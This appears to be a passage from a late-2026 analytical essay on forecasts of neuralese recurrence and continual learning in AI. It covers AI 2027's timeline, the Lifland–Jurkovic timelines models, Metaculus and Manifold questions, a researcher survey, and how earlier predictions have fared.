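The formula assumes the same rate every year, which is probably wrong because more research effort should raise it. If breakthroughs came twice as often, in line with METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic, the annual probability would be 1 − 0.92² = 15%, and the three-year probability would be 39%. But breakthroughs may not speed up by the same factor as progress on well-specified tasks.

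Kokotajlo's own views imply that the rate of such breakthroughs will rise. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025), he named continual learning and data efficiency as the two most plausible limitations of current AI, and thought that either might be only a few years from human level. He also expects automated AI research to bring such advances forward, so much of the probability falls in the years after that research is automated.

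Uncertainty about the rate works in the other direction. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true annual rate is equally likely to be 2% or 14%, which averages 8%. Three years without a breakthrough are more likely at the lower rate, so after them the forecaster should assign a probability of about 60% to that rate and expect only a 6.8% chance of a breakthrough in the fourth year.

History is only a rough check on the estimate of 8% a year. The transformer and trained reasoning were both large advances, and counting just those two between 2017 and 2025 gives an average of one every four years. But neither led to superhuman coders within two years, so neither counts under Kokotajlo's definition. That record is still consistent with the estimate, which implies a 51% chance of no breakthrough in eight years.

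One commenter who replied to Kokotajlo put the rate much lower, at around 0.3% a year for 2025 to 2027, or less than 1% over the three years. The commenter argued that neuralese and continual learning would probably require architectural changes that developers can't make quickly. The experiments of 2026 weaken this argument, since several teams added loops, latent feedback or neural memory to models they had already trained. But the experiments don't support the 8% estimate either, because none of those additions came close to producing a superhuman coder.

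### Where AI 2027's date came from

*AI 2027* is far more specific, with a neuralese breakthrough in March 2027. Kokotajlo explained the date in a comment under Lunt's critique. In 2023 and 2024 he had asked friends at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how soon flagship models would use this sort of architecture, and they generally said it was "a few years away". He said the survey was neither large nor scientific and that he wasn't confident in 2027 specifically, but he asked critics why anyone should be confident that such models were more than a decade away.

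Lab staff know about plans and failed attempts that outsiders never hear of, so their guesses are worth something. But "a few years" from 2023 or 2024 could mean anything from 2026 to 2028, and the answers give no reason to prefer March 2027. The reports about Astra support the staff's answer a little, because a related technique apparently reached a flagship model within that range, though it isn't the recurrence from top layer to bottom layer that *AI 2027* describes.

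The scenario's 2027 date for the superhuman coder was also earlier than Lifland's median of 2030 and Kokotajlo's of 2028. A co-author later described the scenario as roughly their 80th percentile for how fast things might go. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said the team had tried to write what it thought most likely on the most important points. He left open whether that meant the median or the mode for timelines, and broadly agreed with the host that many of the concrete details were individually unlikely.

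*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, set its neuralese breakthrough 23 months later, in March 2027, which is still three months away. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by some of the same forecasters, AI progress has run at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 90% of that pace the 23 months would become about 26, and at 70% they would become 33, which would move the breakthrough to between May 2027 and the end of that year. This assumes that neuralese keeps pace with the rest of the scenario, which it may not.

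### Breakthroughs in the timelines models

The statistical models behind these forecasts have no separate term for a breakthrough. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, built the ones that accompanied *AI 2027*. The simpler of their two models extends the trend in time horizons. It starts from a horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate, and in Lifland's version a superhuman coder needs a horizon of ten years. A working year has 2,000 hours, so this is an 80,000-fold increase, or about 16.3 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling,

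16.3 × 4.5 ≈ 73 months

which leads from March 2025 to about spring 2031. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the total falls to about 37 months, which leads to spring 2028. (The full model also adjusts for cost, for unreleased models and for AI's help with research.) Lifland gave the two curves a probability of 45% each and gave the remaining 10% to a slowing trend.

Lifland and Jurkovic justified the steepening curve by arguing that a system able to do one-month tasks may need little further improvement to do two-month tasks. A breakthrough could also steepen the curve, but their justification did not rely on one.

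Their second model starts from a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds up the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work. Continual learning appears only indirectly. The professional forecasters at FutureSearch allowed 18 months for AI to learn to work without outside feedback, partly because it would need memory to handle the changing wishes of many people. The model also adds time for unknown gaps, with a median of 5.5 months from Lifland and 14.7 from FutureSearch. This addition can only lengthen the forecast, so the model allows for unexpected obstacles but not unexpected breakthroughs.

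The December 2025 model likewise extrapolates time horizons, but ties them to computing power and research effort instead of the calendar. Kokotajlo asked there whether the team should instead "model new paradigms as a % chance per year of changing the slope". Suppose, as an invented example, that automated coding is ten doublings away at four months each, or 40 months. If a breakthrough after one year halves the doubling time, three doublings are complete and the other seven take 14 months. The total is then 26 months, which is 14 months sooner. If the breakthrough has an 8% chance of happening, it brings the average forward by only about one month. So a model that leaves out such breakthroughs can still give a reasonable central date, but it will understate the chance of a very early one.

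Adding a breakthrough probability to a finished forecast carries the opposite risk, because the past trend already includes breakthroughs such as trained reasoning. If T is the chance of reaching a milestone through the trend and B is an independent chance of reaching it through a breakthrough, then

P(milestone) = 1 − (1 − T) × (1 − B)

With T = 40% and B = 12%, the result is 47%. If half of those breakthroughs are the kind that the trend already reflects, B should be 6%, and the result is 44%.

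Changes to the models have mattered more than this. In May 2025, a month after publication, Lifland revised the time-horizon model, which moved its median from August 2027 to February 2029. Most of the shift came from a better treatment of diminishing returns to research. The team later found a programming error in the second model that had made its median about nine months too early.

Forecasters also based their 2026 updates on trends. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The reasons included new measurements and a shorter estimated doubling time, which went from 5.5 months to four.

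By the summer, the forecasters preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 at that point and 20 at the milestone, and thought that the uplift minus one doubled every five months. It then has to grow from 1 to 19:

5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months

That gives roughly spring 2028. The calculation is a forecast of what AI will do, and it gives no estimate of how likely neuralese is, because the result is the same whether the faster coding comes from more training, better notes or neuralese. The summer update's forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible, so they don't account for any decision to hold back.

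### What prediction markets asked

Forecasting platforms have hosted questions directly about neuralese and continual learning, though the questions are worded very differently. Metaculus collects and combines individual forecasts. On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price serves as a probability.

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was 19 June 2027. The middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to September 2028, and 10% of the probability fell after the start of 2030. By November the median had moved to 1 December 2027, but the number of forecasters had also grown from 13 to 49, so the later date may reflect the added forecasters more than new evidence.

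Manifold's *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese?* has strict criteria. The architecture must let an activation pass through part of the network "an arbitrary number of times" without becoming a token. The model must be among the three to five best, and companies or the public must use it. A model that writes tokens still counts if it also feeds activations back to earlier layers.

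Manifold's *By which date will the state-of-the-art LLM use latent space to reason?* has looser rules. A model only has to process a hidden state with the same weights a second time before it writes a token, but it must be the single best reasoning model. Manifold's *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* depends instead on whether people can follow the model's thinking, so written reasoning that drifted into gibberish would probably count even if the architecture hadn't changed.

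The Manifold market *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* requires a conceptual advance that makes general language models better at learning from context. Experts must widely accept it, and the public must have access to models that use it. A paper with very good results, such as *Titans*, isn't enough. The market doesn't require lasting changes to a model's weights, so it could resolve positively without continual learning in the sense used here.

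| Question | Date of value | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, release of neuralese recurrence | November 2025 | median December 2027 |
| Manifold, unlimited hidden recurrence | December 2025 | 38% by January 2027, 50% by July 2027, 87% by January 2030 |
| Manifold, reuse of weights on a hidden state | April 2026 | 39% by January 2027, 57% by January 2028, 65% by January 2029 |
| Manifold, thinking that people can't follow | February 2026 | 70% by the end of 2030 |
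| Manifold, continual learning breakthrough | October 2025 | 40% before 2027 |

These numbers imply far higher rates than Kokotajlo's 8%. The Metaculus median, about two years away, corresponds to a constant rate of roughly 30% a year. The forecasts are compatible because the platforms' questions cover only whether a model uses the technique, while Kokotajlo's estimate also requires superhuman coders.

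The Manifold prices are also less precise than they look. The strict market's values for January 2028 and January 2029 imply a chance of (66 − 54) / (100 − 54) = 26% for 2028, if nothing has happened before then. The same calculation for 2029 gives 62%. There is no obvious reason for neuralese to become more than twice as likely in 2029. The jump more likely arose because only seven people traded in this market, so few that a single trader can leave one date out of line with the next.

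### Whether Astra counts

The values in the table predate the September 2026 reports about Astra, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to it. The wordings differ in how they would treat Astra.

Astra would probably satisfy the rule about reusing weights. The market's creator told a trader who asked about Huginn's design that such recurrent blocks would count, and *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* says Astra probably works the same way. But Astra also has to be the best reasoning model in the creator's judgement, which is based mainly on difficult reasoning tests.

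Astra probably doesn't count under the strict rule, because OpenAI says that it limited the depth. A trader could still argue that it counts because the architecture allows any number of passes, even if OpenAI has set a low number. Astra would also count if its loops shared a cache in a way that lets hidden computation grow with every token. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail to settle either point.

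Metaculus asks about "neuralese recurrence", a term from *AI 2027* that doesn't fit looping within a single token well.

The market about human understanding would probably not count Astra either, because people can still read Astra's reasoning, although it became harder to monitor. The market's creator also plans to defer to Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, if Alexander takes a position. The blog has since published an argument that looping is equivalent to adding ordinary layers, which favours a negative answer.

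If a company released a leading model that fed a hidden state back alongside each written token, the two markets could resolve differently because of their wording. The strict market would resolve positively, but the market about human understanding might not, since the model would still write readable text.

Secrecy adds a further problem. A market can resolve positively only if the public finds out, so

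P(resolves positively) = P(it happens) × P(the public finds out, if it happens)

If neuralese has a 60% chance of reaching a leading model by some date, and the public would learn of it in time in two out of three such cases, the right market price is 40%. Anyone who reads that price as the chance of neuralese reaching a leading model would underestimate that chance by a third.

### Researchers' own dates

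Ten people responded to a 2026 survey of AI safety researchers about continual learning, and one of them asked the organisers not to publish their answers. Five of the seven who answered the question put the probability of continually learning agents being widespread within three years below 50%, and three of those five put it below 30%. Yet four of the six who answered a question about the first transformative AIs thought it more likely than not that they would be continual learners. The survey defined transformative AI as systems that could do the work of most full-time jobs or account for more than half of all wages.

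The organisers called their survey fairly low-effort. On each of the three forecasting questions, the highest and lowest answers were 70 percentage points apart. The seven respondents were not a random sample, since the organisers had approached people in AI safety while writing a series of posts on the subject. Even with a random sample, a result of five out of seven would be compatible with anything from 29% to 96% of the field holding that view.

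The respondents' comments are more informative than their percentages. One respondent gave 40% but would have given 65% for working prototypes that were not widely used because of cost, reliability or security. Another expected continual learning to take 10 to 15 years. A third suggested it might be much closer than the organisers imagined, because agents inside AI companies may already share a lot through code and skill files.

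Well-known figures have also given dates, mostly for different things.

| Who | When | What they forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarkesh Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | median 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | June 2025 | the same | 50% by the end of 2028 |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | July 2025 | continual learning is less difficult than it seems | none |
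| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | solutions to several weaknesses of agents, including this one | about a decade |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic | December 2025 | a satisfying solution to continual learning | probably 2026 |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | February 2026 | skills and context solve most of it | clear within 2026 |

Only Patel and Kokotajlo forecast the same event. Karpathy's estimate of a decade is for fixing weak computer use and limited intelligence too, not just for continual learning. If notes and skill files count as a satisfying solution, Douglas and Mowshowitz could both be right without any change to how models learn.

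In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel noted that the companies were paying suppliers to build training tasks that teach models to use a web browser or Excel, which would be pointless if models could soon teach themselves such things on the job. This is only weak evidence that the companies didn't expect continual learning soon, because a company that expected it in two years might still buy the same tasks to have a model that could use Excel in the meantime.

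### Forecasts that have come due

The boldest forecast with a fixed deadline came in July 2025, when *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments* argued that a neglected line of research on online learning was close to maturity. The post gave about a 75% chance that, by 1 February 2026, a small model would match GPT-4 and have no real context limit because it would constantly update its weights. One commenter put the chance at 10%. The forecast failed, as no model known to fit the description appeared in time.

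*2025 in AI predictions* marked the forecast as false at the end of 2025, a month before it expired, and the forecaster objected to the timing. The forecaster cited new papers on test-time training as the closest match but wasn't sure that the method would scale to GPT-4's level.

A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. The post's score is 0.75² = 0.56, and the commenter's is 0.10² = 0.01. In October 2025, traders put the probability at 9% in a Manifold market inspired by the post, *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released*. Their question was narrower, because the model had to use the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's design and have fewer than 100 billion parameters. One failure doesn't prove that the post's author was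 badly calibrated, since a well-calibrated forecaster who says 75% should be wrong a quarter of the time. But the author expected a research idea to become a competitive language model in six months, much faster than any of the methods in earlier sections did.

In December 2025, the strict neuralese market stood at 5% for the start of 2026 and 22% for July. Both dates have passed, and no leading model is known to have met the conditions by either. The market on a continual learning breakthrough has less than four weeks left. No released frontier model is known to keep learning by updating its weights, though traders could still argue over whether advances in handling long contexts count.

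Douglas's forecast also expires this month. It looks wrong if continual learning means lasting updates to the weights. If saving notes and skills is enough, whether he was right depends on what "satisfying" means. The best system in *Continual Learning Exam*, which could save notes and skills, passed fewer than half of its assignments in October. This result also counts against Mowshowitz's expectation that saving notes and skills would clearly be good enough by now.

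Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too conservative. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) found that its author's 14 January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 looked much too conservative by February. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd himself forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

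These results don't justify raising every probability of neuralese or continual learning. Todd scored forecasts of things like benchmark results and revenue, which can rise through any combination of methods, whereas a forecast of neuralese comes true only if one particular method succeeds. AI progressed faster than most people expected while its weights stayed fixed and its long reasoning stayed in text, which is some evidence that forecasters overestimated how much progress depended on these changes. The finding about company leaders is more directly relevant and is a reason to discount the optimism of Douglas and Amodei slightly.

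Forecasters can avoid many disputes about wording by asking what a model can learn to do instead of how it works. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) checks one such forecast, which gave a 20% chance that an AI would match a top player who had practised the card game Slay the Spire 2 for 50 hours. The AI must not have trained on guides to the game, and it gets about as much time to learn and practise as the player. By mid-year, AI agents could play the game on their own, but the most prominent attempt relied on software highly optimised for the game, which the forecast ruled out.
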